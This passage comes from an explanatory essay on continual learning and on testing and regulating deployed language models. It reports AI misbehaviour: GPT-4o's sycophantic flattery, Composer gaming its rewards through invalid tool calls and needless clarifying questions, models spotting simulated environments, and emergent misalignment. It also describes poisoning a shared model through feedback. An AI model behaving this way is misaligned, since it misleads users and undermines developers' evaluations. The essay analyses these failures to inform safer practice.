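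Tests of old abilities can use the measures of forgetting described earlier, but small losses are hard to detect. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. An update that lowers the true score by one point will usually pass, and such losses can add up over many updates. The developer can catch the accumulated loss by comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint as well as with last night's checkpoint.

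Adding more tests produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 100 tests each night and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, about five will fail every night even when nothing is wrong. With a stricter threshold, the developer would get fewer false alarms but miss more real losses.

Safety tests mostly send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. They cover only the requests that testers thought to include, and they can miss behavior that depends on who is asking. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a model on users' approval, and it encouraged harmful plans only for the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

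A trial on live traffic, often called an A/B test, sends a few randomly chosen users to the candidate model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This exposes the model to situations that test writers didn't anticipate. But a trial that lasts a few days misses problems that users notice later. A customer may take six weeks to find a mistake in an invoice, for example.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint. It doesn't take back invoices that the faulty model has sent, or correct notes that the model has written for later sessions. The model's conversations also remain in the logs, where they may become training data for the next version. If the model learns a bad lesson on the third of the month and the developer finds it on the thirtieth, going back to the checkpoint from the second also throws away four weeks of good lessons. To recover them, the developer has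 to remove the bad material, train again on the rest, and repeat the tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had versions of all these stages in place when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

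OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated the result. Training ended with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

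An extra signal can make training favor flattery even when the main signal scores honesty higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings, the extra signal, give them 0.2 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.88. If they count for three fifths as much, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.24 to 1.12, and training makes flattery more likely.

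| Check before release | What it showed | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behavior | Favored release |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, with none for sycophancy | Did not stop the release |
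| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Favored release |

The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and later said that choosing the numbers was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. Good ratings in the test therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the model had improved in any other way. A developer who trains on customers' approval needs at least one test that doesn't depend on approval.

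The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems such as deception and unreliability could stop a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It also planned to let volunteers try models and give feedback before release.

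This is an early account by the company responsible, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the problem. But of the checks it describes, only having people spend time with the model picked up the problem, and a nightly release would leave the least time for that check. The fault was also unusually easy to see once millions of people were talking to the model. A less obvious fault, such as a slight increase in wrongly split invoices, might have stayed in service for months.

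### Safety behavior after further training

The April update rewarded behavior close to the fault it produced, but other experiments show that a model can lose safety behavior through training unrelated to safety. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. New training can then damage that ability, just as it can damage older abilities such as using French.

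Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless data could make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after separate rounds of training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment, and programming. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get harmful help that succeed, rose after training on the harmless data and rose further when the data also contained harmful examples.

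Part of the explanation may be that safety training changes less than it seems to. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites research finding that this training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues the way it began, refusing after "I can't help" and helping after "Certainly". Training on thousands of examples in which the copy starts an invoice at once could therefore make a compliant opening more likely for other requests too. *SafeAnchor* also cites a finding that further training pulls models back toward their behavior before safety training, and that the pull is stronger in larger models. If that is right, size may not protect safety behavior even if it gives some protection to other abilities.

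A model that learns from its work would go through many rounds of fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* argues that the loss of safety behavior accumulates from one subject to the next, and that existing defenses address only a single round. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) calls this loss a structural property of fine-tuning, because the weight changes can do damage even when the data is harmless. It adds that research on penalties and replay has concentrated on preserving task performance, not safety behavior.

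Some evidence suggests that developers can prevent the loss of safety behavior. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) estimate throughout training how risky the model is becoming, and use the estimate to restrict the weight updates. The estimate comes either from a judge that evaluates safety or from a predictor that uses the model's internal activity before it answers. In models with 3 to 8 billion weights, this preserved safety behavior while the models performed competitively on the new tasks. Goel and colleagues conclude that the apparent trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training methods that don't adapt, and isn't fundamental. Tests on models this small are limited support for such a broad conclusion, but the result does suggest that the loss isn't inevitable.

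Training on a narrow task can also cause unintended changes in how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, so that writing it no longer deceived the user.

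The experiment doesn't predict how often this would happen in deployment, because ordinary work logs aren't made up entirely of bad examples. But it shows that developers need to test more than the subject of an update. If the wholesaler's manager has taught the copy to backdate invoices, the developer should test the candidate's honesty as well as its bookkeeping.

Someone may also plant a bad lesson deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from one user with no special access can lastingly change a shared model's behavior for everyone, including what it states as fact and how secure its code is. The effect was weaker in most open-ended answers. They used small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial services. General ability scores stayed roughly the same, so a developer who checked only those would probably miss the change.

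Limiting how much any one account can contribute to an update would help against such manipulation. But it would also limit true lessons that come from a single account, such as the port authority's rule or the discovery of a dangerous drug combination. To tell a rare true lesson from a planted false one, the developer has to check the lesson's content, because counting how many users reported it won't help.

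### A released file that never changes

Safety reviews, benchmark scores and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* argues that losing this certification, not the cost of computing, holds back learning in deployment. The paper proposes a way to update a model while keeping its released file identical, bit for bit.

Many released models use only 4 bits per weight, enough to distinguish 16 levels. The software rounds each weight to the nearest level and multiplies it by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose three neighboring stored values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 then becomes 0.20 in the file. *In-Cell Learning* calls this interval a cell and trains the model by moving weights only within their cells:

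w = w_file + M · tanh(s · z)

Here w_file is the value in the released file, and M is how far the weight can safely move in either direction. The number z comes from a low-rank product like the one in an adapter, and s is a fixed scale. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell. With a margin of 1% of the cell's width on each side, M is 0.049 in the example. If tanh reaches 0.6, the weight in use is 0.2294, which still rounds to 0.20. The operator stores the update in a small separate file and can withdraw it by deleting that file.

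The researchers checked this by rounding every trained weight again, up to 24 billion per model. The check succeeded in all but two runs. In each of those, one weight out of 1.4 billion had left its cell.

This guarantee covers the released file but not the behavior of the model that customers use, which has different weights. *In-Cell Learning* does not claim that the original tests still apply after an update, and one of its experiments shows why they can't. The researchers took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. Rounding the resulting model's weights would have reproduced the approved file exactly, but the model was useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for the released model.

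Successful updates also lowered some of the model's test scores. In a cycle of six, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 percentage points, and three other scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A hospital that relied on the original scores would have to retest the model after each update.

The cells also fill up. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update left 78% to 85% of the room available before it. At 80% per update, about a quarter remains after six updates. The operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights into a new file, but this ends the guarantee for the old one. In six-update runs on a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers did this after every second update, and about a third of the stored codes changed each time. A certificate for the original file would have covered the reference version for only the first two updates.

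These runs are nevertheless among the better evidence on repeated updates. With replay, the model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But it was losing plasticity. Its score on a newly learned task fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 over another.

An ordinary low-rank adapter, kept in a separate file, also leaves the original weights intact. *In-Cell Learning* reports that moving such updates into the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text in all sixteen completed comparisons where training had not gone wrong, so the method does more than preserve the original weights. An auditor also gets a fixed version to compare each update with, but someone still has to make the comparison.

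### Periodic inspections and checks before release

AI researcher Stephanie Chan thinks the problem extends well beyond certificates. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, given at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and at two universities in February 2026, she argued that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model. Developers train that model on feedback about how it should behave and expect the result to last. If the weights keep changing, developers can't rely on the trained behavior to last or the test results to stay valid.

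Chan connects this to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which a change in one place can force changes elsewhere. The insecure-code experiment fits this picture, since changing how the model wrote code also changed its statements about people. The result suggests that a developer can't protect a model's values just by leaving them out of the training data.

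Patel makes a similar argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's predictions about continual learning and applies it to regulation. Most proposals for regulating AI assume that a company trains a model, tests it and then deploys it. If the model changes every day because of millions of work sessions, Patel says, there will no longer be a meaningful separation between training and deployment. If governments want safety evaluations at all, he would rather they inspect developers monthly or quarterly, and he warns against locking in rules now for a technology that may soon look different.

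Patel is right that a single test before the first release would become less informative as the model kept learning. An update could add a dangerous ability, or weaken the model's refusal to use one, months after the test. Inspectors who return regularly could also examine things that testing one checkpoint doesn't reveal, such as slow drift, records of incidents, and whether the developer filters users' feedback properly.

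But inspections find problems after they have reached customers. The GPT-4o update was in service for about four days before OpenAI began rolling it back. An inspection on one randomly chosen day a month would have had about a 13% chance of falling within those four days, and a quarterly inspection about 4%. If a new version had helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack, finding the fault at the next inspection would not undo the damage.

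A model that learns in daily batches exists as a finished checkpoint before each release, so the developer can run automatic tests on it every night and refuse to release it if it fails. Only a system whose weights change during conversations has no such checkpoint, and even then the developer could hold back changes until they had passed some tests. Daily updating mainly removes the time for slow work, such as expert testing. It therefore makes sense to do that work at regular intervals rather than before every release, while still running the automatic tests every night.

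Patel predicts that developers will feel pressure to release their best models earlier, because a model kept inside the company learns nothing from customers. His example is Anthropic's Mythos, which he says the company used internally from February but did not release to the public until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, those four months would have given competitors a head start in experience. Each extra week of testing would delay the model's learning from customers, a drawback that doesn't exist for a model with fixed weights.

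### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have already tried another approach: approving a range of future changes in advance. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include those for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain products that already need outside safety approval. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

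Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. For systems that continue to learn, *Article 15* also requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against people who tamper with the training data.

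These duties do not apply yet. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 8, 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 (instead of August 2, 2026) for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the text of the article on the Commission's website does not yet include the amendments.

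The exception suits a narrow system better than a general one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer periodically retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. A provider could anticipate this retraining and set limits on the change in accuracy, but changes beyond the assessed limits could still count as a substantial modification. CERRE, which received support or input for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft, says regulators need to clarify where routine updates end. The Commission is preparing guidelines.

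General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare changes with. A company that turns one into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The wholesaler's invoicing copy probably falls outside the high-risk rules, however often its weights change.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes the estimate to other systems that advise on anesthesia and monitor patients for complications afterwards. An update within the approved plan makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the other systems were validated with the old estimates, so their warnings may become less reliable even though those systems haven't changed. Each system can stay within its approved limits while the combination gets worse. The same could happen at any firm that feeds a continually learning model's output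 into older software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

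Under such a plan, the manufacturer still tests each update before releasing it. The regulator approves the testing procedure once rather than every version, so the manufacturer can update frequently without waiting for a monthly inspection. This works when the manufacturer can specify what will change, as with software that reads one kind of heart scan and retrains on more scans of the same kind. The developer of a general model doesn't know what customers will teach the model next month. The developer could commit to limits on forgetting, harmful answers and the influence of any one account, but those limits would protect customers only from the kinds of failure its tests can measure.

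## What products already do, and how the forecasts have fared

By September 2025, the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, was releasing new model weights several times a day. It had started with Tab, a small model that tries, after every keystroke, to predict the programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the edit, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. This response comes within seconds and concerns a single suggestion, so credit assignment is hardly a problem.

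### Rewards from the Tab key

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

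0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4 this is +0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so training favors making a suggestion when the expected reward is positive and staying silent otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with the same problem in 2022 by adding a filter, whereas Cursor changed the model's weights. Copilot's filter scored each case using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the previous suggestion was accepted, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%.

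The training method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint before it can collect data for the next update. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. So the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which reduces interruptions for users but doesn't make it better at programming.

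### New weights for Composer every five hours

Composer is a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor also trains on live use because a simulation can reproduce the user's computer fairly well, but not the user. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that a model also sometimes detects a simulated environment and tries tricks to earn a better reward there.

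In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from current or nearly current weights. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

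Sending out the new weights is the easy part. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but one training step changes only some of its weights. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that the differences can be 20 times smaller than the full model. They usually reach a distant data center in under a minute, and the servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Every server ends up with exactly the same weights. At that size, an update is roughly 400 billion bits, not far from the trillion in Hinton's comparison, so a commercial product already does this half of what Hinton described. But Cursor collects the records and trains centrally, rather than having the copies compute and average their own gradients.

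The measured gains are small. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and the model responded 10.3% faster. If the second figure is a relative change, a dissatisfied follow-up rate of 10% would have fallen to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the number of users, the margins of error or how many updates produced the gains. Both user measures probably overlap with the training rewards, so they are weak evidence of improvement in anything else, as were the ratings in OpenAI's test of its sycophantic update.

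### Two ways Composer gamed its rewards

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file, when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer avoided the negative reward it would have received for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad behavior.

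The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and the model wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer therefore began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring that share and then changed the reward. It had wanted restraint from Tab, but an agent that keeps asking questions isn't doing its job. Avoiding risky edits would also raise the proportion of edits that stay in the code, so the 2.28% gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the model made.

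Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users want working code. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more reward must be better. But neither of these rewards captured that, and somebody at Cursor had to find the flaw. Programming is also a favorable case because users can run the code, whereas the customers in Kongsilp's experiment couldn't check their bookings.

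### What a narrow product avoids

Catastrophic forgetting is a smaller problem for Cursor than for the maker of a general assistant. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own editor, and that it has to free the weights from "distractions" to take in more data. Most customers would not notice if Composer could no longer use French. The wholesaler would quickly notice a loss like that, because its copy writes to suppliers in three countries and applies several tax codes.

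At one update every five hours, a model would go through about 34 a week. That could be the longest publicly described series of successive updates to a large language model. Cursor has published a curve of the training score over successive checkpoints, but no measure of what the model retained after a hundred of them.

Live training also needs a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. It can't repeat each task many times as a simulation can (16 or 128 times in Dzhulgakov's examples), and each failure wastes a real user's time. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient", partly because processors sit idle waiting for on-policy data.

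Most of Composer's ability comes from sources other than live use. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. It was built on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits further pretraining and reinforcement learning on top of that model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the successor was built on the same Kimi weights, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks and with hints placed at the exact point of a mistake, much like those in OpenClaw-RL. The announcement doesn't mention live updates. If training started again from Kimi, Composer 2.5 would have gained what Composer 2 learned from live use only if Cursor trained it in again.

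It is also unclear whether lessons specific to one user reach others. If a cycle uses 2 billion tokens, a customer who contributes 100,000 of them supplies one part in 20,000. A habit that annoys thousands of programmers will affect the average, but a rule that applies to one company's code probably won't. Cursor has published no example of such a rule passing from one customer to another. It is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would keep each organization's lessons separate.

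Cassano expects the time between updates to grow again as tasks get longer. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets it only at the end. In an extreme case, the feedback would be a customer paying an invoice six weeks later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a finished result.

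Programmers' feedback can improve a model even when it is incorporated more slowly. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that new Copilot models, developed partly in response to such feedback, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. These figures also come from the company itself and aren't directly comparable with Cursor's.

Cursor's accounts of five-hour updates date from the spring of 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). It is not publicly known whether SpaceX still updates Composer several times a day.

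### Phones that train a shared keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has spent much longer pooling what many devices learn. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* dates the first working version to 2017. Gboard uses small language models to predict the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. These models are trained in rounds, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how a server selects a small subset of phones for each one. The phones send back only their weight changes, not what their owners typed, and these changes are merged. A phone can take part only when it meets conditions such as charging and being on an unmetered network.

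This is closer to Hinton's picture than Cursor's system is, because the copies do the learning themselves. But weight changes can reveal what somebody typed, so in 2022 Google added differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee for every possible outcome is

P(outcome with her data) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without her data)

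A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the finished model will have memorized a certain phrase if one user's phone takes no part in training. If the phone does take part, the chance can rise to at most 0.27%. By 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had such a guarantee, and Google had decided to require one for every future launch.

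Like averaging, the guarantee blocks rare lessons along with secrets. The model can still learn a slang word that ten thousand people type, but almost certainly not the port authority's rule. Gboard is strong evidence that copies can pool common habits through their weights, but it was never meant to pass on individual discoveries. Its models are also small enough to train on a phone. Google uses larger ones for proofreading, and Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes work on privacy-preserving synthetic data for models of that kind.

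### How general-purpose models change

Transformer reported in January 2026 that the weights of frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, stay frozen once the models are in service. It also reported that Claude's memory of a user is a database separate from the weights.

Developers train later versions of a model on some users' ratings and conversations, as OpenAI did for the sycophantic update, but they don't appear to update the weights from live use at short intervals. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that developers discard the experience a deployed model gathers.

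| System | Source of the lessons | When new weights reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Suggestions that users accept or reject | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer (early 2026) | Users' responses to the agent's work | As often as every 5 hours |
| Gboard | Typing, through weight changes computed on phones | When Google launches a new model |
| General-purpose assistants | Data the developer has selected | With a new version or an occasional update |

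OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months, under its own name. New versions came quickly in the autumn of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in mid-November that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index. Later that month, Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving newsletter covered Gemini Neon and two OpenAI models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

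Separate versions let customers refuse an update. In *AI #197*, from early December, Mowshowitz judged the new Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he continued to rely mostly on Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression. If a service changed its weights every night under the same name, a dissatisfied customer could not go back to an earlier version unless the provider kept one running.

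Each version of a model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. If an assistant learned from its users' conversations every day, it could discuss yesterday's election with web search switched off. In November 2026, the Russian edition of *Inc.* wrote that developers fill gaps in a model's knowledge with web search, outside databases or by updating the model, which can cost millions of dollars.

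The same article describes Synapse, a kind of update from the Georgia Institute of Technology that needs fewer resources. Its developers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup that Brazil wins. One language model wrote news stories, questions and examples of right and wrong answers about these events, and the model being updated trained on them. Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% using one of the best alternative methods. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and ordinary search did better on those questions. Nobody had yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

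Tests of repeated learning from users are also at an early stage. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on logs of earlier conversations, deployed it to simulated users, and trained it again on their feedback. Every method it compared improved the model in both rounds. This is encouraging, but there were only two rounds, and the test set covered the same kinds of task as the training. Google's sleep framework and the Qwen model that edited its own weights are also experiments, not services. The Rio Times notes that the self-editing paper calls for a person to approve every model made this way.

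Between October and early December 2026, no developer of a leading general-purpose model seems to have announced that it continually updates the model's weights from live use. A company could still be doing so unannounced. It can change a model without changing its name, and users could not tell a slight nightly change from the random variation in answers. It might also run such a model only for its own staff. A version that worked well would be much harder to hide, because customers would notice that their corrections lasted from one month to the next, and the company would want to advertise it. So there is fairly good reason to doubt that any public assistant learns its job through continual weight updates, but little reason to rule out trials.

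### Inconvenience and low returns

Greenblatt has argued that developers could already train models continuously during deployment. He thinks they don't because it is a nuisance to run and, without more research, would improve performance only a little, while easier improvements are available elsewhere. Fan and colleagues take a similar view of what is possible, and are quoted in The Rio Times as calling the separation between training and inference "a limit of our tools".

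Cursor's experience fits this explanation well. It had to build a way to record users' reactions, a pipeline for the data, a fast release process and automatic tests, and it reported gains of two or three percent in users' responses. A general assistant would face further difficulties. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* points out that the developer's servers usually can't reach the environments where customers use the model, and that building a reward for every new kind of job is impractical. Many businesses also refuse to let developers train on their data.

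But low returns partly result from the technical problem. An update brings little because the model learns too little from each example, the rewards are unreliable, and a broad model has many abilities to lose. Greenblatt names the first two as weaknesses. If the model could learn something lasting from one correction by the wholesaler's manager without getting worse at anything else, the same pipeline would be worth far more, and companies would put up with the inconvenience. His explanation accounts well for why developers haven't used current methods more widely, but it doesn't show that those methods would give people what they mean by learning on the job.

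The research partly supports both sides. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* states that the field still lacks effective methods for learning directly from conversations. Yet using the paper's own method to train a model on real conversations improved its instruction-following scores without making it worse at other things. If that result holds for larger models and repeated updates, developers may have been missing a modest benefit.

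Frozen weights are sometimes also a deliberate choice. Transformer observes that they keep malicious users from easily teaching a model to be racist. Nathan Lambert compares a model that quickly adapts to each person with the algorithms that select social media posts, and given the companies' incentives, he would rather they didn't offer such a model to the public at all.

### The forecasts so far

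Around the end of 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, the forecast looks wrong if read strictly, though "satisfying" leaves room for argument. Composer's live updates are a real advance in 2026, but Tab was already learning from its users before Douglas made the prediction. Memory files and longer contexts also now help assistants carry more from one session to the next. If that counts as a satisfying solution, the forecast did much better, but it is then no longer about learning that updates a model's weights.

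Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave the publication Transformer a stricter standard. A system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new information without overwriting the old. Cursor's engineers still decide what counts as a good response, and they have had to correct their criteria at least twice. Liu also doubted that Google's Nested Learning was a breakthrough, saying it probably just made models "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led that work, said it might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted that it was.

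In August 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His claim is harder to score because he set no date and didn't say what the evidence was. The 2026 results on small models make it more plausible, since several methods reduced forgetting considerably. The lack of any announced product is only slight evidence against it, because a problem can be easier than it looks and still take more than sixteen months to solve.

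Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. Nobody can check that estimate until someone solves the problem.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted more concretely that a fictional company's leading model would get new weights every day from January 2027. Each day's version would be trained on data that the previous day's version produced. January 2027 hasn't arrived yet. The company keeps this model for its own use and trains it largely on synthetic data, so the forecast could come true even if customers saw no change and the model learned nothing from offices like the wholesaler's.

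The views of Patel and Ilya Sutskever have held up better so far. Patel said in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major gap that nobody would close within the next few years, and Sutskever agreed that the gap mattered. Eighteen months later, every general-purpose model whose workings are public still lacks continual learning. But the period Patel named isn't over, and the gap can persist without holding models back as much as he expected.

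On that second point, his critics have a good case. Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world even without continual learning. In November 2026 he reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. The original was far too long for the context windows of one or two million tokens that Transformer described in January, so the work must have relied heavily on files kept outside the context. Achievements like this don't require a model to learn an employer's habits over six months, and the proof checker reliably checks every line. They are strong evidence that models can do difficult intellectual work despite Patel's gap, but little evidence about whether a model can get better at a job like invoicing.
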